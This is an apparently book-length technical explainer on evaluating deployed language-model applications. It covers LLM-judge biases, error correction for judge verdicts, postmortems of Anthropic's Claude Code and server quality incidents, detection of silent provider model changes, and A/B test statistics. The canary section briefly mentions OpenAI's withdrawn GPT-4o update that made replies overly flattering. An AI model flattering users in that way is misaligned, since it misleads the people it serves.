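Length bias used to mean a preference for longer answers, but its direction now depends on the judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judges preferred longer answers and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Lukassen and colleagues (2026) tested five language models, and all of them penalised a good answer when it was padded. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, but an average over ordinary answers can hide a strong effect of padding.

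Tone still affects new judges. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 language models were also biased. Rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop. A retailer testing a more sympathetic prompt should still check whether its judge is biased by the sympathetic tone.

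Judges also tend to favour answers from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues compared how each family's answers did with a judge from the same family and with other judges, which controls for answer quality. All four families did better with their own family's judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiar wording may be part of the reason, since text from their own family was easier for the judges to predict. However, *Play Favorites* (2025) found the effect in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges.

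Family bias persists even when the criteria are precise. Pombal and colleagues used requirements that code could verify, such as whether a program passed a test, and most judges were more likely to excuse failures in their own output than in output from unrelated models. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias moved scores by up to 10 points. A panel of judges from several families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Family bias matters most when a deployer chooses between models from different companies. If both versions use the same model with different prompts, the bias should affect them about equally.

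### What judges fail to notice

Fox and colleagues studied a more basic weakness. Hospitals use AI tools to write notes from recorded consultations, and published audits find that omissions are the most common error. The researchers, whose lead author works at the evaluation company Composo, built 500 pairs of notes. Each pair contained a clean note and a copy with one fact removed, added or altered.

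The study tested eight judge designs, varying whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge answered yes/no or gave a score, and whether it was asked once or eight times. When facts had been added or altered, the judges rated the flawed note below the clean version 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When facts had been omitted, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is what random guessing would give.

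In real use, there is no clean copy of a note to compare it with. The two yes/no judges that looked for missing facts flagged about 41% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of clean notes. Changing the wording, taking more votes and automatically optimising the prompt all failed to produce a usable detector under the study's standard settings.

Omissions are probably hard for a judge to catch because they leave no text to examine. Fox and colleagues got better results by listing the facts in the transcript and then checking whether each one was in the note. A pipeline built this way caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean ones. A single long prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost. Both methods still missed most omissions, and both failed when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

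The main experiments used one model family with its reasoning turned off, so the exact figures may not apply to other judges. A judge from a second family, which couldn't run without reasoning, caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms. However, it had the same gap in detection rates between omissions and other errors.

The retailer could use the same remedy by listing what every refund reply must contain, such as the amount, the deadline for returning the headset and who pays the postage, and then checking each item. This would be better than asking a judge whether the reply is complete, which will probably achieve little.

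### User ratings

Customers know things that no reviewer can see, such as whether a replacement headset arrived. Their ratings can reveal an irritating tone or an unsolved problem, but customers can't reliably detect false statements, especially ones they want to believe.

Uneven response rates can also distort the share of negative ratings. Suppose 10% of customers are unhappy, and 10% of them leave a rating, compared with 2% of the others. Out of 10,000 customers, 100 unhappy and 180 satisfied ones respond, so about 36% of ratings are negative, more than three times the true share of unhappy customers. If these response rates stay constant, a rise in the share of negative ratings is still a useful warning.

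### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge flags 12% of the retailer's replies. To estimate how many are really faulty, the deployer needs to know two things about the judge. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of faulty replies that it flags. Specificity is the share of sound replies that it passes, or one minus the false positive rate. The flagged replies are a mixture of real faults and false alarms:

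flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges this into a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of replies as faulty, the true rate is 0.07/0.75, or 9.3%. If the specificity is 0.92 instead, the true rate is 0.04/0.72, or 5.6%. In a sample of 200 sound replies, the difference between those two specificities is only six wrongly flagged replies.

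The calibration sample, the set of replies that people label to measure the judge, adds uncertainty. Suppose reviewers label 100 faulty and 200 sound replies, and the judge flags 80 of the faulty ones and passes 190 of the sound ones. It then flags 12% of 10,000 new replies. If its sensitivity (80%) and specificity (95%) were known exactly, the 95% confidence interval for the true fault rate would be about 8.5% to 10.2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that includes the uncertainty in the calibration sample, which widens the interval to roughly 5% to 13%.

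Running the judge on a million replies would barely narrow that range. Labeling more replies, particularly sound ones, would narrow it, because most of the uncertainty here comes from the specificity. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the interval can also widen sharply for a weak judge, one whose sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the correction formula then divides by a number close to zero.

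Using a judge can give a less precise estimate than human labels alone. If reviewers read 300 random replies and found that 9.3% were faulty, the margin of error would be about 3.3 percentage points, slightly smaller than the judge achieved with 300 labels. Lee and colleagues made the same comparison for seven judges on human votes between chatbots, and human labels alone gave the more precise estimate every time. On an easier benchmark, a judge with correction did better than human labels alone.

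A stronger reason to use a judge is that the deployer can reuse one calibration sample for many estimates and track changes. If the flagged rate rises from 12% to 14%, the corrected rate rises by 2.7 percentage points if the judge's specificity is 0.95 and by 2.8 if it is 0.92. The change is much less uncertain than the level, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Those rates may shift if, for example, a new prompt makes replies longer and the judge penalises length.

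### Combining many scores with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a general method for combining many automated predictions with a small number of trusted labels. It works for numerical scores as well as yes/no verdicts. In its simplest form, it takes the average judge label over all the replies and adds the average difference (human label minus judge label) in a random sample.

Suppose the judge flags 12% of 10,000 replies, and reviewers read 500 of them at random. The judge flagged 12.4% of those 500, but the reviewers found only 9.6% to be faulty. The judge's rate was 2.8 points too high, so subtracting 2.8 points from 12% gives an estimate of 9.2% for all 10,000 replies. If the judge wrongly flagged 24 of the 500 and missed 10 faulty ones, the margin of error is about 2.4 points, compared with 2.6 for the human labels alone. A more accurate judge would reduce the margin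 further. A refinement of this method, called PPI++, adjusts the weight given to the judge's scores to reduce the uncertainty.

Lee and colleagues show that simple PPI becomes biased if the fault rate in the labelled sample differs from the rate in the traffic. The Rogan–Gladen formula allows for that difference, but it requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the sample and the traffic. PPI with a fresh random sample therefore seems safer for a one-off estimate, and Rogan–Gladen is useful when the labelled sample deliberately contains extra faults.

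### When to renew the labels

Calibration goes out of date when the judge, the application or the traffic changes. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes catching silent updates to the judge's model with an anchor set, a fixed group of human-labeled replies that the judge rescores at intervals. The replies never change, so a shift in their scores beyond normal variation must come from the judge.

An anchor set can't reveal problems in how the judge scores new kinds of reply. If the retailer switches to a model from the judge's own family, the judge may become more lenient while its scores on the old anchors stay the same. The same can happen when customers start asking about a new product. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this loss of agreement with people "judge drift", and it can occur even if nobody changes the judge.

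Researchers often measure a judge's error rates on one kind of material and apply them to another, which is hard to justify without a test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On the labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity 91/94. The researchers applied the same error rates to pairs in which people had written both comments, although the labelled set had no such pairs. They call this assumption plausible but untested.

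The only way to detect this kind of drift is to keep labelling recent output. During its experiments, Netflix had people rate about 300 new explanations a week and retuned the judge when agreement fell too far.

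## Why do drops in quality reach users before the monitoring shows them?

A company can score replies accurately and still miss a drop in quality if the drop affects only some users or is too small for its tests to detect. This happened to Anthropic in spring 2026, when users of its coding agent, Claude Code, complained for weeks before the company found the causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, attributes the problems to three changes to the software around the model. The changes did not affect the API, which other companies' programs use to call the model.

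### Three changes to Claude Code

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the screen seemed frozen. Internal tests showed slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. Anthropic had known about the loss before release but misjudged how much users would mind.

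The change of 26 March contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, which records why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session that had been idle for over an hour, but the software deleted it again on every later turn. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The deletions also prevented the reuse of earlier computation, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits early.

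This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. A typical automated test starts a new session and finishes within minutes, so it would never trigger a bug that appears only after an hour's pause. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Finding the cause took over a week, and Anthropic released a fix on 10 April.

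Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case, but some customers use them often. Simon Willison (2026), a developer who wrote about the postmortem, had 11 such sessions open at the time. He estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no drop in quality. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reverted the change on 20 April.

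Small tests can't reliably detect a three-point drop. MarginLab runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a day's pass rate has to change by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant. The threshold is 4.8 points with 350 tasks and 2.3 with 1,400. Because it shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, detecting a three-point drop takes about 900 tasks, or 18 days of testing, and the prompt line was live for four days.

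Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. The changes affected different users at different times, so the overall effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline.

Outsiders could document the symptoms more easily than the causes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that the model increasingly edited code without researching it first. One suspected cause was a setting that hid the model's reasoning from users, but Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that it changed only the display.

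### The server faults of 2025

Anthropic had a similar episode in August and September 2025, but those faults were in the servers that run its models. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across servers misrouted many more requests. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

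A configuration error on 25 August occasionally made the model produce Thai or Chinese characters in reply to English prompts, or obvious syntax errors in code. The next day, engineers deployed a rewrite of the code that picks each token and removed a workaround they thought was no longer needed. Removing it exposed a bug that sometimes discarded the most probable token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

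Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and canary groups all failed to catch these faults in time. The company says its evaluations were too noisy, and missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. On its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), the company announced two resolved bugs on 9 September and added three days later that one of them also affected another model.

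Complaints that a model has got worse are a poor signal because they are common and often wrong. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, thought one of the faults in Claude was notable for that reason. OpenAI's investigation of its coding agent, Codex, was less conclusive than Anthropic's. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported a combination of smaller faults and shifts in behaviour rather than a single large fault. An outside developer later found another fault. According to Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, it shipped on 1 October 2025, before OpenAI published its findings, and lasted until January 2026. It appeared only in release builds on some users' setups.

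### How averages and tests hide faults

Suppose 10% of replies are normally poor, but a misconfigured server gives poor replies 50% of the time. If 0.8% of requests go to that server, the overall share of poor replies rises from 10% to 10.32%. A company would need to score about 140,000 replies from before the fault and 140,000 from after it began to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise with a standard test. If it compared replies from the misconfigured server with replies from normal servers, 30 from each group would usually be enough.

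The share of affected requests also understates how many people notice. If each message has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sends 100 messages has a 55% chance of at least one bad reply. Anthropic's system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so the bad replies were concentrated among fewer users, some of whom got many in a row.

The retailer should therefore break down its fault rate by application version, model, type of request, length of conversation and time since the customer's last message. Monitoring more segments produces more false alarms, so the retailer could set immediate alerts on a few and use the rest to investigate complaints.

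A test set of any size will miss a fault if none of its cases creates the conditions that trigger it. The retailer could move the test system's clock forward to include conversations that a customer resumes the next day.

Staff use is a weak check on quality if staff run a different version from customers. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public build. According to Apidog's *Is CodeX Getting Dumber?*, OpenAI also standardised internal use of Codex and removed over 60 feature flags (switches that turn on parts of a program for some users). Twenty independent on/off flags allow more than a million combinations, too many for any team to test.

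Releasing several changes together can hide the harm that one of them does. The length limit went live on the same day as Opus 4.7. *AI Assurance* (2026) considers a simultaneous change of model and prompt the riskiest kind of update and recommends isolating each change before testing the combination. These invented test scores show why:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70 | 68 |
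| New model | 76 | 73 |

A team that compares only the old version (70) with the new one (73) will see an improvement and release both the new model and the new prompt, even though the new model with the old prompt would have scored 76.

### Versions and prompt ablation

To connect complaints with changes, a deployer should record on every trace the version of everything that can alter a reply. This includes the system prompt, the model, the reasoning effort, the tool descriptions, the document index and any active flags. An engineer can then check whether the bad replies share a version.

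Prompt ablation means removing one line at a time and running the same cases with and without it. For a 40-line prompt and 900 cases, this takes 36,000 runs, plus 900 with the full prompt, and the team should repeat it for each model. Ablation can miss overlapping lines. If a prompt has two instructions to be brief, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both would help. Anthropic says its length limit did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so it makes sense to remove groups of related lines too.

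An unchanged total score can also hide changes that cancel out. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of test requests for which two versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, declining, handing over to a person or authorising an action. Suppose the old and new versions each hand over 50 of 500 requests, but only 35 are the same. The handover rate is unchanged, yet 30 requests (6%) have a new outcome, and an engineer can read all 30. This measure won't detect a refund that is still authorised but for the wrong amount, so the team also needs to check the content.

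### Shadow mode and canaries in practice

Shadow mode would suit a change like the length limit, because a judge could compare the two prompts' replies to the same live requests. The retailer's shadow copy could look up real orders, but its refund function would only record the proposed amount.

Shadow mode would have been less useful for Anthropic's other two changes. It can't show whether users would accept slightly worse answers in return for shorter waits. It could have revealed the deleted reasoning only if the shadow copy kept its own session through the hour-long pause, because a copy that received the live version's history at every turn would always have had the reasoning intact.

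Canary releases need measures of quality as well as the usual error rates and response times. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) points out that a prompt change that makes replies 20% more sycophantic produces no errors. OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o update, which it withdrew in April 2025, was a failure of this kind.

The deployer should set the rules for withdrawal before the canary starts, because a team that wants to launch can usually find an excuse for a bad number. The retailer might decide to:

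- assign whole customers to the canary, so that a resumed conversation stays on one version;
- withdraw the change after any refund that is over the limit or lacks an identity check;
- withdraw it if, after 1,000 conversations in each group, the canary hands over at least five percentage points more of them to staff;
- wait at least three days before expanding the canary, so that some customers return to old conversations.

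If the normal handover rate is 20%, chance alone would produce a five-point gap in that direction less than 1% of the time.

A canary tests a change only under the conditions of its first few days. Anthropic's routing fault became serious more than three weeks after it began, when the company made another change. In 2025, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. After the 2026 faults, it also promised to roll out any change that might reduce intelligence gradually, with soak periods in which the change waits before wider release.

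### What rollback can't undo

To roll back quickly, the deployer must keep the whole old version available, including its prompt, model, settings and documents. Combining the old prompt with a new model creates a different version, which may be untested. The provider may also withdraw the old model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note in *Silent Updates* that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September.

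A rollback changes only what the application does next, so reverting a prompt doesn't repair code that the agent has already written. The damage may also surface late. InfoQ quotes a user who warned that in automated pipelines, drops in quality are "silent until 3 tasks downstream".

Suppose a faulty version of the retailer's assistant issued 400 refunds in two days. If the traces record the version, staff can list all 400 and compare them with the policy. They can pay customers who received too little, but recovering overpayments is harder, and some customers may have acted on a false promise, as Moffatt did. The faulty version's promises also remain in the history of open conversations, where the restored version may repeat them. A person should review those conversations before the assistant continues. Holding refunds for a few hours during a canary would be safer, because staff could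 still cancel them.

### Detecting a change in a rented model

An application that runs on a rented model can change its behaviour even when the deployer has changed nothing. Abraham and Bucknall reviewed the public documents of nine model providers. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. A deployer should request a specific version where it can. But filters, server software or numerical precision can still change under a fixed name, and none of the nine providers lets outsiders verify that the model they receive is the one the provider evaluated.

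Alarms for errors won't detect such changes, which usually take between a day and several weeks to notice, according to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026). The deployer can check for them by repeating fixed prompts and comparing the answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes statistical tests of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a finding that 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) did not match the original.

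Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a monitor that works in these steps:

1. Send 800 short requests and convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. Measure the distance between these answers and an earlier baseline.
3. Pool both sets, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a distance at least as large. If only 5 of 1,000 splits do, chance is an unlikely explanation.
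4. Repeat every few hours and combine the evidence until it passes a threshold.

In controlled tests, the monitor detected changes of model, version, serving software and numerical precision at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. On live services, one alarm led the provider Parasail to confirm that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every check of one model raised an alarm, so the alarms didn't distinguish a new change from the model's constant instability.

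Cheaper methods examine only the first token of each answer. Some APIs return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each of several tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned log probabilities.

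*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes from the output text alone. The researchers look for prompts where two candidates for the first token are almost tied at temperature zero, so that even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie. Each check takes 15 requests, and hourly checks cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint a year. In tests on small models that the researchers altered, an altered model received a higher change score than an unaltered one about 90% of the time. They found suitable prompts for up to 78% of live endpoints.

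Accuracy on live services is much less certain. The 2026 study monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and flagged eight lasting changes, but a provider's public changelog directly confirmed only one. In the 2025 study, the researchers asked four providers about some of the 37 suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details, so nobody outside these companies knows how many were real.

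An alarm also doesn't show that quality has fallen or that the provider swapped the model. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that system prompts added by a provider can distort text enough for such tests to wrongly flag an honest provider for substitution. Passing a test is also limited evidence, because *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) notes that the result covers only the sampled answers. Faults that affect few requests are especially easy to miss. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a check of 15 requests has only an 11% chance of including at least one of them.

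These methods would have missed all three Claude Code changes, because the API was unaffected. A deployer therefore also needs to test its whole application regularly. *PRISM* (2026), a system for the Yellow.ai customer service platform, reruns its full test suite every day to detect drift within 24 hours. But if each of 200 tests passes 95% of the time, about ten will fail by chance every day even when nothing has changed, so the team should rerun failed tests before investigating them.

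Running both kinds of check helps locate a fault. If the model's answers to the fixed prompts and the application's test results shift on the same day, the provider is the likely source. If only the application's results get worse, the deployer's own prompts, documents and software are the first places to look.

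## How is an A/B test run on a change to a language model application?

An A/B test can show whether a change to an application leaves customers better off. Tests with fixed prompts can detect a change in the application, but they can't show whether it helps customers, because that depends on what the customers do next. In an A/B test, two groups of users, called arms, use different versions of the application and otherwise differ only by chance. The deployer can calculate how large a chance difference is likely to be.

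### The plan

Suppose the retailer wants to add an instruction to its system prompt to ask one clarifying question before proposing a solution. Before the test starts, the team might write down a plan like this:

| Choice | The retailer's plan |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A clarifying question helps the assistant resolve more problems without staff |
| Unit of randomisation | The customer |
| Main metric | Share of customers whose problem the assistant resolves without staff, currently 60% |
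| Guardrail metrics | Average wait for a reply: at most one second longer. Customers who leave before getting an answer: at most two percentage points more |
| Sample size | 9,300 customers in each arm |
| Duration | Four full weeks |
| Decision rule | Release if the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is above zero and the intervals for both guardrail metrics are within their limits |
| Emergency rule | Pause after any refund that is over the limit or lacks an identity check |

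*Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation*, a guide from Microsoft's experimentation team, advises choosing metrics that could prove the hypothesis wrong. It also recommends computing a core set of metrics in every test, because a change to one feature can damage another.

The test's duration depends on traffic. If 5,000 eligible customers contact the retailer each week, reaching 18,600 will take just under four weeks. Running the test for full weeks is better than running it for a round number of days because weekend customers may have different problems from weekday ones.

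### Why to randomise users or organisations

A/B tests commonly assign users by hashing each user's ID into an effectively random number that stays the same on every visit. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (Zhang, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a 54-day test at Google Labs of a tool that designs app screens from written requests. The team hashed users into 1,000 buckets and started with 1% of users in each arm for four days. It then gave 100 buckets the old version and another 100 a new version with an extra planning step.

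Randomising single messages would spoil the comparison, because each reply depends on the conversation so far, and the old prompt would often have to continue a conversation that the new prompt had started. Randomising whole conversations avoids this, but a returning customer may get the other version, and their first experience will affect how they react to it.

A company that sells an assistant to other businesses may have to randomise by organisation, since colleagues share documents and administrators may insist that all staff get the same version. Microsoft also warns against relying on browser cookies in long tests, because a user who clears them can be reassigned to the other arm.

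When a deployer randomises users, it can't treat their conversations as independent. Some customers always have difficult problems, so ten conversations with one customer contain less information than ten with different customers. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of conversations per user, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same user. With 10 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. Ten thousand conversations from 1,000 users therefore provide only about as much information as 3,600 independent ones. If the change has no effect, an analyst who ignores this correlation will still find a "significant" difference about 24% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The simplest remedy is to calculate one figure per user and compare the averages of those figures.

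The loss can be much greater for organisations. With 200 employees per company, a correlation of only 0.05 gives a design effect of about 11, so each company counts as roughly 18 independent people.

The team should check that users were split as intended before it reads the results. With a 50/50 split, a gap as large as 10,000 users in one arm and 10,400 in the other would occur by chance only about 1 time in 200. One version may be crashing before the software records the visit, and the missing users may then be those with the worst experience.

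Microsoft also compares both arms with users outside the experiment. In one test on Microsoft News, a configuration error removed the search box from both arms. The arms looked alike, so the team found the fault only by comparing them with users outside the test.

### How many users a test needs

The usual formula for comparing two proportions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

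where n is the number of users in each arm, p₁ is the current rate and p₂ is the rate the team wants to be able to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false positive when the change has no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is as large as the team assumed.

To detect a rise in the resolution rate from 60% to 62%, the retailer needs

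n = 7.85 × (0.240 + 0.236) / 0.02² ≈ 9,300 customers per arm

Detecting an improvement of one point instead of two would take about 37,500 conversations per arm, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample. These figures assume one outcome per customer. If each customer had 10 conversations, with a correlation of 0.2 between their outcomes, detecting the two-point improvement would take 2.8 times as many conversations, about 26,000 per arm, from only 2,600 customers.

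Now suppose the assistant gives dangerous advice about a damaged battery to 1 customer in 10,000, and the new prompt doubles that rate. To detect the increase, the retailer needs

n = 7.85 × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000 customers per arm

At 5,000 customers a week, the test would take about 90 weeks. By the end, about 47 customers would have received dangerous advice under the new prompt and about 24 under the old one.

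The test with 9,300 customers per arm provides almost no information about this harm. Even if the new prompt doubles the rate, there is about a 15% chance that none of the customers who receive it get dangerous advice. Zero cases in 9,300 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, three times the old one. An ordinary A/B test therefore can't rule out an increase in rare harms, however good its main result. To address rare harms, the retailer has to rely on tests that deliberately create the dangerous situation, on guardrails, and on investigating every case that occurs.

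### Getting more information from the same users

Much of the variation in a metric comes from differences between users that existed before the test. CUPED (controlled experiment using pre-experiment data) removes some of it by adjusting each user's result for the same user's past:

adjusted result = Y − θ(X − average X)

Y is the user's result during the test, X is the same measure from before it, and θ is the slope of the line that best predicts Y from X. Suppose the resolution rate for users given the new prompt is 3 points higher than for the other users during the test, but was already 1 point higher before it. If θ is 0.5, the adjusted improvement is 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 points.

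According to Microsoft's *Deep Dive Into Variance Reduction*, the adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − R², where R² is the share of variation that past data can predict. With an R² of 0.4, the retailer would need about 5,600 customers per arm instead of 9,300. *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2013) reports cutting the variance by about half on Microsoft's search engine Bing, which improves precision as much as doubling the number of users.

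The gains from CUPED vary widely. In one part of a Microsoft product, they were equivalent to no more than 5% extra traffic for over two-thirds of metrics. CUPED would probably also do little for the retailer, because most customers who report a broken headset have never contacted the assistant before. It should work better for an assistant that staff use every day. The past data must come from before the test, because the new version may have affected anything recorded later.

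Leaving out users whom the change can't affect may help more. Suppose the new instruction applies only to refund requests, which come from one customer in five. A 2-point improvement among those customers is only 0.4 points across all customers, and detecting it would take about 235,000 customers per arm. If the retailer analyses only the customers who ask for refunds, it needs 9,300 of them per arm, which requires about 47,000 customers per arm overall. The retailer has to identify refund customers in the same way in both arms, for example by classifying each customer's first message, before either prompt has affected the conversation.

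### Looking at the results early

Stopping a test as soon as a live dashboard shows a significant result raises the false positive rate. The usual test compares the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the change had no effect, with a threshold of 5%. This gives a 5% false positive rate only if the team checks the result once, because each further check is another chance for a random fluctuation to cross the threshold. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how fast the false positive rate grows with repeated checks and which stricter threshold keeps it at 5% overall.

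| Number of looks | False positives if p < 0.05 is enough to stop | Threshold that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

Pocock applied this to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and last look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. This would have been significant in a single planned test, but with five looks the p-value had to be below 0.0158, and Pocock judged the result "interesting but inconclusive".

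This approach, called a group sequential design, requires the team to fix the number of looks in advance. Other methods allow any number. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) defines p-values that stay valid whenever the team decides to stop. One way to build them is to divide the probability of the data if the change has an effect, averaged over a range of possible effects, by the probability of the data if it has none. If there is no effect, this ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs, so a team can check it continuously and stop when it reaches 20.

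*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which nothing had any effect and checked the results after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. Ordinary p-values gave a false positive in about 35% of the surveys, while an anytime-valid method gave one in fewer than 5%. However, anytime-valid methods usually need more data to detect a real effect than a single test at the end.

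Weekly looks are probably enough for the retailer, but it can check for harm every day and wait until the end to declare a benefit, because stopping early when customers are suffering doesn't make a false claim of success more likely. Early benefits and early harms can both disappear. In the Google Labs test, the share of conversations in which users asked for corrections seemed to rise in the first nine days but was flat over the full 54.

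### Many metrics

Testing many metrics raises the chance of a false positive, as does checking the results many times. Optimizely's *Product Experimentation Pitfalls, Post #3* (2018) describes a test with four variants and 25 metrics. That makes 100 comparisons, and about five of them should look significant by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so with five metrics each p-value must be 0.01 or lower. This limits the chance of any false positives to 5%, but it misses many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the results that a team declares significant. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. Every result up to the last one that passes counts as significant. If the five p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.028,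 0.20 and 0.60, one result is significant under Bonferroni and three are under Benjamini–Hochberg.

Naming one main metric before the test avoids most of the problem. The retailer can then use the other metrics to explain the result or suggest the next test.

A change must pass every guardrail metric, so adding more metrics raises the chance of rejecting a good change without making it easier for a bad one to pass. A harmless change with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent guardrail metrics has only a 59% chance of passing all five.

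Zhang and colleagues report 51 intervals, covering 17 metrics over three periods, without correcting for multiple comparisons. By chance alone, two or three of these intervals would exclude zero, but seven do. Some of the adverse effects they found, such as fewer tasks finishing within 100 seconds, are therefore probably real. The overall rise in server errors is less certain because its interval (0.1% to 9.6%) barely excludes zero.

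### Testing a cheaper model

A company that switches to a cheaper model usually hopes that customers won't notice. An ordinary test that finds no significant difference doesn't establish that the models perform equally well, because a small test often misses real differences. With 500 customers per arm and a resolution rate of 60%, the margin of error on the difference between arms is about six percentage points, so the cheaper model's resolution rate could be five points lower without the test finding a significant difference.

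A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the new model is not unacceptably worse than the current one. The team first decides the largest loss it would accept, called the margin, and approves the model only if the confidence interval rules out a greater loss. Suppose the retailer sets a margin of two points and the cheaper model's resolution rate is 0.5 points lower, with an interval from 1.9 points lower to 0.9 points higher. The model passes because the interval excludes a loss of more than two points. If the interval had extended to 2.3 points lower, the model would have failed, even though the difference was not statistically significant.

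If the two models are equally good, the retailer needs about 9,400 customers per arm for an 80% chance of passing the test with a two-point margin, or about 37,700 per arm with a one-point margin.

The choice of margin can decide the result. In the Google Labs test, the correction rate was 37.9% with the old version and 38.1% with the new one, and the interval for the relative change ran from −2.0% to +2.7%. The new version would pass with a 3% margin but fail with a 2% margin, so a team that chose the margin after seeing the interval could also choose the result.

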